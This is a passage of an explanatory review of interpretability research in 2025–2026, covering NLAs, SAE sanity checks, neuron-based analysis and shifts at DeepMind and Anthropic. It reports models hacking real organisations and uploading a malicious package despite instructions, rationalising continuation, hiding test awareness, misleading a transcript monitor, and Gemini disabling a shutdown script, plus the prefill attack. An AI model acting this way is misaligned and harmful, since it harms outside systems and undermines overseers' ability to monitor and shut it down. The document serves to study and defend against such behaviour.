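NLAs also detected when the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. An NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, both about designing tests.

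But on the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a reader would have flagged from the model's own words. The team sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript, and even tokens next to an explicit remark about the test had descriptions that didn't mention it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

The researchers then returned to the hidden-objective audit. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the data. This is a real improvement over the baselines, but an NLA that read a later layer missed the idea of reward-model bias. The team had also extended the earlier grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. That was reasonable, because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it helped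 the new tool.

The main criticism of NLAs is that their descriptions contain fabricated claims. For a text about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, so auditors read the descriptions for repeated themes.

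These rules of thumb come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. A claim that the model privately suspects a test is much harder to check, and nobody knows whether the same rules apply. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a language model, so it can infer something plausible that isn't in the activations. A linear probe has far less room to do this. Dubach argues in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that even repeated themes need independent validation before they count as findings. Dubach also worries that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the reader, much like Amodei's warning about training on the scan.

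Compute also limits the method. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each token it explains, so the team considers it impractical to cover more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

### Investigating real attacks

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, because they kept writing that they were.

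In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation for the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. When researchers showed the model's tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the attack, the model had clearly treated them that way in only about 1% of its actions. Adding more signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but barely changed what the model did. It abandoned the upload only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

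All of this evidence came from the model's behaviour. The interpretability team used two tools to add evidence from its activations. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model had referred to a simulation, descriptions from the first tool, an NLA, indicated that the environment was real. The second tool, the template lens, compares activations with the average activations that precede a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

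The difference is small. Anthropic called these results "inconclusive on their own" and took them as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express. In some descriptions, the model was also "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the NLA might only have been describing the text. Anthropic said it trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting this kind of evidence.

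A second case included a better control. In 210 answers, an unreleased research model had said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. The NLA gave stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of these. It gave none in the control answers, where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

Anthropic made many changes after the attacks, but there is little sign that these findings prompted them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already described the company's response at the end of August, including new monitors that stop a model when it tries to leave its test environment. Other changes followed from the behavioural evidence. Anthropic added impossible hacking tasks to its pre-release tests, and it concluded from training experiments that removing some alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training had been a mistake.

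The investigation did produce one good argument for interpretability. Anthropic checked the Mythos 5 attack with one of its ordinary monitors, a language model that reads transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on Mythos 5's written reasoning. When the team removed that reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. A method that reads activations might be harder to mislead, but in this case the team raised the rate just by deleting text.

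### Probes that work in production

Probes get less attention than NLAs, but companies use them to block unwanted activity. Anthropic's released models run with classifiers that block hacking requests. The company had switched these off for the exercises, but when it tested them on the three attacks, their "probe classifier scores" for the models' actions flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript. A single flagged turn can end a session. The word "probe" suggests that the classifiers use activations, though the company didn't explain how they work. They also flagged many turns before the models reached the internet, when the models were doing what the exercise asked, so they detect hacking but can't tell whether a model has gone beyond its instructions.

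In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers similarly reported that their work on probes for detecting cyberattacks had informed the probes that protect public versions of Gemini from misuse. A year earlier, the company's interpretability team had found that a plain probe detected harmful requests better than SAEs did.

### How much credit belongs to reverse-engineering?

The cases look quite different when sorted by the three standards:

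| Case | Truth | Usefulness | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs in the hidden-objective audit | Strong, because researchers knew the answer | Doubtful, because plain search did very well | None, as it was an exercise |
| Steering Sonnet 4.5 | Moderate, with random latents as a control | Good, since ordinary tests had stopped working | Changed how far to trust the tests |
| Jacobian lens | Moderate, with steering results that agree | Unproven against simple baselines | None reported |
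| NLA and the answers in Russian | Strong, with matching training data | Good for finding the cause | Gave Anthropic a fault to correct |
| NLA and template lens after the attacks | Weak | Small addition to behavioural evidence | Little sign of any |
| Deployed probes | Modest, since a probe doesn't explain a mechanism | Good | Direct, because they block requests |

The attribution graph for the 491 case is the clearest example here of reverse-engineering in the narrow sense, and it confirmed a hypothesis that had come from another tool. Subtracting the activations for two sentences or training a probe didn't require understanding a circuit. The part of an NLA that writes descriptions is a black box, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and it can't show how a model computes anything.

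Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept most of the successes in this table and still argue against the bottom-up approach. Their claim that the returns are "roughly nonexistent" would be harder to defend if "interpretability" is meant broadly, because companies now rely on some of these tools.

Reverse-engineering may deserve some indirect credit. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 used an SAE to compare versions of the model, which is how they noticed its latents for fake content growing. People who had spent years studying activations also knew which experiments and controls to try. This is a good reason to employ such people on audits, but a weaker reason to fund more research on circuits.

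Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which examined its own models with methods its researchers had developed or refined. The company benefits if its audits look effective, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations. It has also published unflattering results, such as the weak findings about the attacks, and has released both code and trained NLAs for open models. But the case studies are selected examples. Readers don't know how often auditors ran the same tools and learned nothing, so they can't tell how useful an auditor should expect the tools to be.

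For the attacks, at least, outsiders will be able to check some of Anthropic's account. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, for an investigation of at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the attacks and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information with it.

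## 2025 and 2026: tests of whether the explanations are true of the network

An auditor who relies on a latent for "fake or suspicious content" assumes that it reflects something the model has learned. Researchers can check such assumptions by applying the same method to a network that has learned nothing. If the explanations look equally convincing there, their appearance is no evidence that the method works. Some saliency maps failed a test like this in 2018.

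### Explaining untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and replaced their weights with random numbers. In one version, the random numbers had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised everything else. They also used the models' weights from before training.

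The researchers trained SAEs on each network's activations and picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A Llama model wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it. To score the explanation, the Llama model then read passages with some tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the latent.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores were about the same whether the network was trained or random. Training made more difference in the smallest model, as it had when Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check on Anthropic's one-layer model. But the gap narrowed in larger models, the ones people want to audit.

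One likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar activations each time. An SAE can find a latent for them, and "responds to the word Tuesday" is a correct explanation of that latent, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network fresh random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so that repeated words no longer had the same input, and the scores fell almost to chance.

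Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores missed. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it tended to be lower, and the latents didn't become more complex in later layers.

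Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs learn something extra from trained networks, not that they learn nothing extra. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted considerably more from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to anything as simple as a single word in the input.

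### SAEs with random parts

A more direct test is to build data from known features and check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional activation space and made each example by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths, so the data fitted the superposition hypothesis exactly. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which gave it the right size and sparsity for the data. Nobody knows the right values for a real model.

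When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. In one of these designs, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent within about 37 degrees of the feature's direction. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. It keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, which may make it less likely to converge on a wrong solution.

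In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs now accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is a bad result for anyone hoping to find a rare but dangerous feature, and nobody could have detected it from the reconstruction score.

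Real networks may be easier in one respect. The artificial data was very crowded, with 20 features active among 100 activations, whereas the team's main SAEs for a real model had 160 active latents in a layer of 2,304 activations. However, the artificial features were independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues think realistic correlations would make the task harder.

The real model was Gemma 2 2B, whose true features nobody knows. This time the researchers kept the model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the encoder normally. In another, they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the decoder.

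They then gave the SAEs some of the field's standard tests. The probing tests used one or five latents to detect properties such as the sentiment or language of a text, and guessing would score 0.5. In a causal editing test, researchers might replace some of the latents for Paris with those for Tokyo. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for one SAE design, averaged over three training runs:

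| SAE | Variation explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions nearly fixed | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, and their headline comparison uses a different baseline for probing than for editing. Across several designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the gaps were often small. On one-latent probing, the SAE with fixed random directions achieved 87% of the trained SAE's improvement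 over guessing.

The baselines were also only partly random, because training could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. That is enough to bring it within about 53 degrees of almost any feature, while most random directions in a space this large are close to 90 degrees from any given feature. When the researchers tightened the limit to about 18 degrees, the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so this freedom explains only part of the result.

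The interpretability scores need a similar qualification. The SAE with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained one, but this score depends only on which text activates a latent, and the baseline's encoder was free to learn that. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

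### Dead salmon and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond. Analyzing a brain scan involves testing many small regions separately, and the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. If a team tests 10,000 regions of a dead brain and each has a 5% chance of passing, about 500 will appear to respond.

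Méloux and colleagues think interpretability has the same problem and needs similar reforms. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights. Some of its activation patterns correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove the correlations. Cases are harder when an effect is well above chance but a random network produces one just as large.

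Their deeper worry is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Suppose two components, A and B, each detect French, and a network treats a sentence as French if either of them does. A researcher gives it a French sentence and runs four experiments:

| Experiment | What the network reports | Prediction of "A does it" | Prediction of "B does it" | Prediction of "either is enough" |
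|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both on | French | French | French | French |
| Switch off A | French | Not French | French | French |
| Switch off B | French | French | Not French | French |
| Switch off both | Not French | Not French | Not French | Not French |

If the researcher only leaves both components on or switches both off, all three explanations predict the results perfectly. Switching off one component at a time shows that only "either is enough" is always right. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example of this redundancy. In larger networks, nobody knows in advance which experiments will distinguish the rival explanations.

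Méloux and colleagues propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They define its risk as

L(e) = average over experiments q of D(actual result of q, result predicted by e)

where D measures how wrong a prediction is. If D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, "A does it" and "B does it" each have a risk of ¼ over the four experiments, and "either is enough" has a risk of 0. A researcher who had considered only explanations with one component would find a tie at ¼. The tie means that the evidence can't choose between the two, and the remaining risk is a warning that neither is adequate.

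Under this proposal, researchers would declare which experiments and kinds of explanation they considered. They would report the remaining risk and how much the explanation changes with different data or random seeds. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers would report all of them. They would also repeat the analysis on networks that lack the mechanism, such as ones with some parts reset or with randomly rotated activations.

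Many of these checks take little computing power because they don't require retraining the model. With B random versions for comparison, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. Anthropic used ten random latents as a control in its steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Ranking a real direction against ten random ones cannot give a p-value below 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so a larger control group would have made the result more convincing.

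Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm might reject the idea that explanations are only useful models. Méloux and colleagues reply that this person still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Performance on tasks, which Nanda's team might consider a better test than statistics, can also mislead if nobody checks how well the method would have done with a random network.

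The proposal exempts exploratory work, in which researchers are only looking for hypotheses. That seems reasonable as long as somebody then tests the hypotheses. Anthropic's researchers did this when they checked the training data for the cause of Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. The training data gave them evidence from outside the network, so the NLA's descriptions didn't have to be the only possible account of the activations.

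### Were neurons readable all along?

Researchers built SAEs because they thought networks store unrelated features in the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that they had misread the original evidence, which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah studied the image network InceptionV1 and found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, says no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

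He also now thinks the famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata's best experimental evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data but used architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things.

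This shows that an image network doesn't have to be tangled, even when it is short of neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more. Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

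Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The 90% figure isn't directly comparable, partly because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles. The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and advises readers not to rely too heavily on the number.

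He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These functions look unrelated to someone who examines the neuron only at the end of training.

People are good at finding connections. If a shared V shape is enough for an auditor to decide that a neuron responding to cats and cars has one job, a determined auditor could probably connect many other pairs. A fair control would mix examples from two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same auditor attributes the mixture to a single job. Tracking how a neuron changes during training is better evidence than a clever label, because it can show that one job developed from another.

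### The critics and the companion paper

The essay received a lot of praise. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. Goodfire therefore had a commercial interest in how people received the claim, though this doesn't affect whether it is true.

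Experts in the field were less enthusiastic. Christopher Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

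Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because they measure different things. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how thousands of neurons together determine whether a model refuses a request. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

On 10 November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts in each layer and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

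That result shows that most of the weak activations matter little, but it doesn't show that the strong ones are meaningful. To test that, the researchers had AI agents describe each neuron. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to some mentions of Colorado.

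A harder test was to switch off a neuron and replace its activations with ones predicted from its description. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single function or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some have several unrelated meanings.

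Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both when the model had to name the author of one of the Gospels and when the answer was John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who looked only at the text that activates this neuron might reasonably conclude that it has two functions, although it has only one when judged by its output.

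In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. They report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as SAEs had. But neurons need no extra training, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Analysing neurons suggested that most of the unlearning methods tested hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, which supports Nanda's suspicion.

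### How many neurons does a token need?

Goodfire's pruning figures came from one model, so a group called inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so bigger models are sparser by that measure. But they also have many more neurons, and the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

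No person could read 286,000 neurons for every word a model processes, even if each neuron had a perfect label. AI agents might be able to, and an auditor who wants to explain one behaviour might need far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful. The number of neurons is therefore a good reason not to expect a complete account that people can read, but a weaker reason not to use neurons to answer particular questions.

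The group also found that Goodfire's way of counting made neurons look sparser. Goodfire had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share that Goodfire's rule kept rose from about 8% to 18%, although a better ranking of the neurons brought it down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already grouped similar tokens together. The group hasn't yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the router depends less on which token it is sorting.

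None of this tests Cammarata's 90% figure, which concerns what neurons mean, not how many a model needs. The group plans a labelling study to test it. It is also unclear how well the findings transfer to the leading companies' models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong author testingthewaters, who admired Goodfire's work, regretted that outsiders have no way to know, but expected at least some of it to carry over.

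### What the answers would mean for the work on SAEs

If Cammarata is right about language models, much of the SAE effort went into working around a problem that better tools for reading neurons would have reduced. That mistake would be especially embarrassing because the work would have rested partly on a circuit that researchers had found only once.

But Templeton and colleagues, who built SAEs, compared random latents with random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the latents clearly easier to interpret. Cammarata can answer that the tools for reading neurons were poor in 2024. Comparing neurons and latents in one modern model, with equally good tools and the same auditors for both, would show whether that explains the difference.

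SAEs could still be useful in some places even if each neuron had a single job. Many SAEs, including those in both random-baseline studies, work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A model has far more neurons than the residual stream has entries, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap there. Researchers might want help separating them, although they could start from the neurons' own directions instead of learning a new dictionary.

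If networks do rely heavily on superposition, SAEs addressed a real problem, and the synthetic test suggests that most designs solved it badly. Years of work on SAEs would then have produced a negative result, but one useful to anyone building a better method. Someone who accepts Cammarata's account can't use the synthetic test this way, because its data was generated with the kind of superposition he disputes.

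It is also possible that existing SAEs learned many real features but that the standard measures can't be used to identify which ones are real. In that case, findings with their own controls, such as the steering of Sonnet 4.5, would still hold. The claim that newer SAEs were better than older ones would be much harder to defend, because it rested mostly on measures that partly random SAEs could also do well on.

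The controls that exposed this weakness needed little computing power. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on a single GPU, a tiny fraction of the computation Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope.

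## December 2025 to December 2026: leading teams change priorities, and the case for full understanding

Google DeepMind's team had already stopped judging its work by reconstruction and sparsity when Korznikov and colleagues published their partly random SAEs in 2026. On 1 December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had also given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Its new approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, was to start from a safety problem, use the simplest method that works and measure progress on tasks. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Between the two announcements, several researchers argued that reverse-engineering whole networks was still worth pursuing.

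### How a pragmatic project works

A project begins with a goal that would clearly matter for safety, such as catching a model that is secretly scheming against its developers. The team calls this goal a North Star. Researchers usually can't study it directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can score on today's models. They judge a proxy by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. Reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because the team couldn't say which goal a slightly lower error would serve.

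The researchers then start with easy methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, steering it or training a probe. Another is the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This requires no knowledge of the activations, and the team was surprised that it worked better than any other method at getting models to reveal secrets.

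The team still allows research driven by curiosity but limits its time, aiming to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working. At the end, the researchers must show that what they found lets them do or predict something. If they can't, they may extend the deadline once. They also prefer to explore current models, because a tiny one such as GPT-2 small may have quirks that no modern model shares. Wang and colleagues' work on names would therefore have needed a special justification.

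Two weeks is very short for basic science. DeepMind's team accepts that some research, such as designing new architectures, needs longer, and it cites Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, then five people, as a group that succeeded by working differently. Lindsey's team would take an interesting question and experiment freely until they understood the answer. Lindsey found tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help before then. DeepMind's researchers admired the results but doubted that many of their readers could safely work this way.

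### Why Gemini disabled the shutdown script

The team's main example of trying easy methods first is its study of Gemini and the shutdown script. The model solved maths problems in a text terminal, running a command called next_task to get each new one. The researchers told it that the next call would shut it down before it had finished all the problems. But it had access to the shutdown script, shutdown.sh, and models sometimes disabled the script even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

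That looks like self-preservation, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had a more innocent explanation. They began by reading the model's reasoning, because methods that use activations were expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was trying to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and sometimes it put the maths first. The team tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, so they didn't investigate further.

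The experiment shows that the unclear instructions mattered. It doesn't completely rule out a weak preference for staying on, because a model with such a preference might also obey an explicit order. The explanation also doesn't cover every model, since Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's researchers had no access to those models' activations, so they could only guess that a model trained for coding treats a script it can disable as another puzzle to solve.

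### Anthropic's reasons for changing

The study went quickly because Gemini wrote down the considerations it was weighing. Newer models may do this less. In the December 2026 update, Lindsey gives this possibility as one reason for his team's shift towards work that should help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, released the month before, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning internally, people who read only the outputs will miss more, so Lindsey wants monitors that inspect the activations directly.

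The UK's AI Security Institute had raised the same concern as Anthropic a day earlier, writing in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

This is a better argument for interpretability than its defenders had in 2023, when Segerie could say that prompting a model and reading its answers would nearly always work better. But it is an argument for reading activations, which linear probes also do, so it supports research on circuits only if probes turn out not to be enough.

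The team's other reasons also concern present needs. Its forensic investigations often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

Anthropic has moved its emphasis a long way, but it still does some basic research on networks and still studies their components. Lindsey describes research on model cognition at several levels of abstraction, and on generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. The Jacobian lens is part of this work, and Anthropic was still improving it in October. The new version sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate table of average slopes for each, and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, published their work on individual neurons weeks before the update.

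### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered DeepMind's team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which gave his own opinion, not OpenAI's. He used "ambitious interpretability" to mean research that aims to fully understand how networks work.

His first argument is that understanding makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. He compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values, guess at the cause, and try again, or can use a debugger, which shows the program's whole state, and discover several wrong assumptions at once. A developer who wonders whether a well-behaved model is scheming is in a similar position, because the model's outputs may reveal very little.

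Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast today's models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break eventually, and that their users are hoping they last long enough. DeepMind's team expects the first dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current ones, so it has less reason to worry about this. It also points out that much of what interpretability researchers have learned doesn't carry over to new models.

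Gao thinks ambitious work has good ways to measure progress, although its critics often complain that it has none. One measure is to replace real activations with ones predicted from an explanation, a test that Goodfire later ran on neurons.

Another is causal scrubbing, which tests whether a component carries only the information that an explanation attributes to it. Suppose someone claims that a head in GPT-2 small passes on only the position of the repeated name. If that is right, the model should do just as well when researchers replace the head's output with its output on any other sentence that has the repeated name in the same position. The real heads also carry a little information about the name itself, so this claim would fail.

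Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of. He takes this as proof that the field has plenty of room to improve. He thinks researchers should move to stronger tests from the weaker ones they use for now. But a paper that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than the last one, so he wants the field to give more credit for rigour. A sceptic could draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the zeros, especially after several years of work.

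### Sparse circuits

Gao's best evidence comes from his team's work on circuit sparsity. The team trains a new model in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. Researchers then have far fewer connections to trace when they look for a circuit.

The improvement over 2022 is large. The circuit for choosing between Mary and John had 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total, and left out the multilayer perceptrons. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

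The new circuits also passed a slightly harder test. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with its average over similar sentences about names, while Gao's team used averages over all the kinds of text the model had trained on. Averages over similar sentences can contain useful hints. Suppose a head outside the circuit has an average output of 2 on those sentences, which later layers use to predict a name, and an average of 0 over all text. Wang's method would leave that hint in place, whereas Gao's would remove it, so Gao's team would have to include the head in the circuit if the hint mattered.

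But these results come from models the team built to be interpretable, so they don't show that anyone can explain GPT-2 small this well, let alone Claude. The models are also small, and Gao accepts that the approach itself can't scale to leading ones. Even in these small models, neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits he reports. That is a serious gap for someone who wants to understand everything in a model, and Greenblatt had asked for explanations of randomly chosen parts in 2023.

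Gao has ideas for closing some of these gaps. Researchers might link a sparse model to an existing one on a narrow range of text to explain part of the existing model. They might also build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and find recurring patterns in it that would help with GPT-2. He guesses that extending the techniques to existing models is tractable. If he is right, the small models were a sensible place to start, though DeepMind's team would still ask what researchers had learned from them about a model that people use.

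### Shah's doubts, and a test with tiny models

Rohin Shah replied that full understanding, taken literally, is probably impossible. An AI model absorbs much of the detail of the world it learned from, and no person can hold all of that in mind. Gao might answer that a person only needs to be able to look up the answer to any particular question, given enough time. Shah thinks this fails too, because to be sure of one answer, the person must show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network would overturn it, which again requires knowing the whole network.

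A defender of full understanding could make the still weaker claim that studying mechanisms gives more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, even if it never proves anything. Shah was once more optimistic about this, but changed his mind partly because GPT-2 small has backup heads and heads that make the right answer less likely. Such components make even modest explanations hard to get right. He also wondered why anyone would still call such a modest aim ambitious.

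Despite their disagreement, Shah likes most of the research that Gao recommends and wants some people to do it, partly because it may still apply to very different AI systems. He mainly objects to chasing something wonderful that probably can't exist. Gao concedes that full understanding might not be possible but thinks research is for taking big risks that could bring big benefits.

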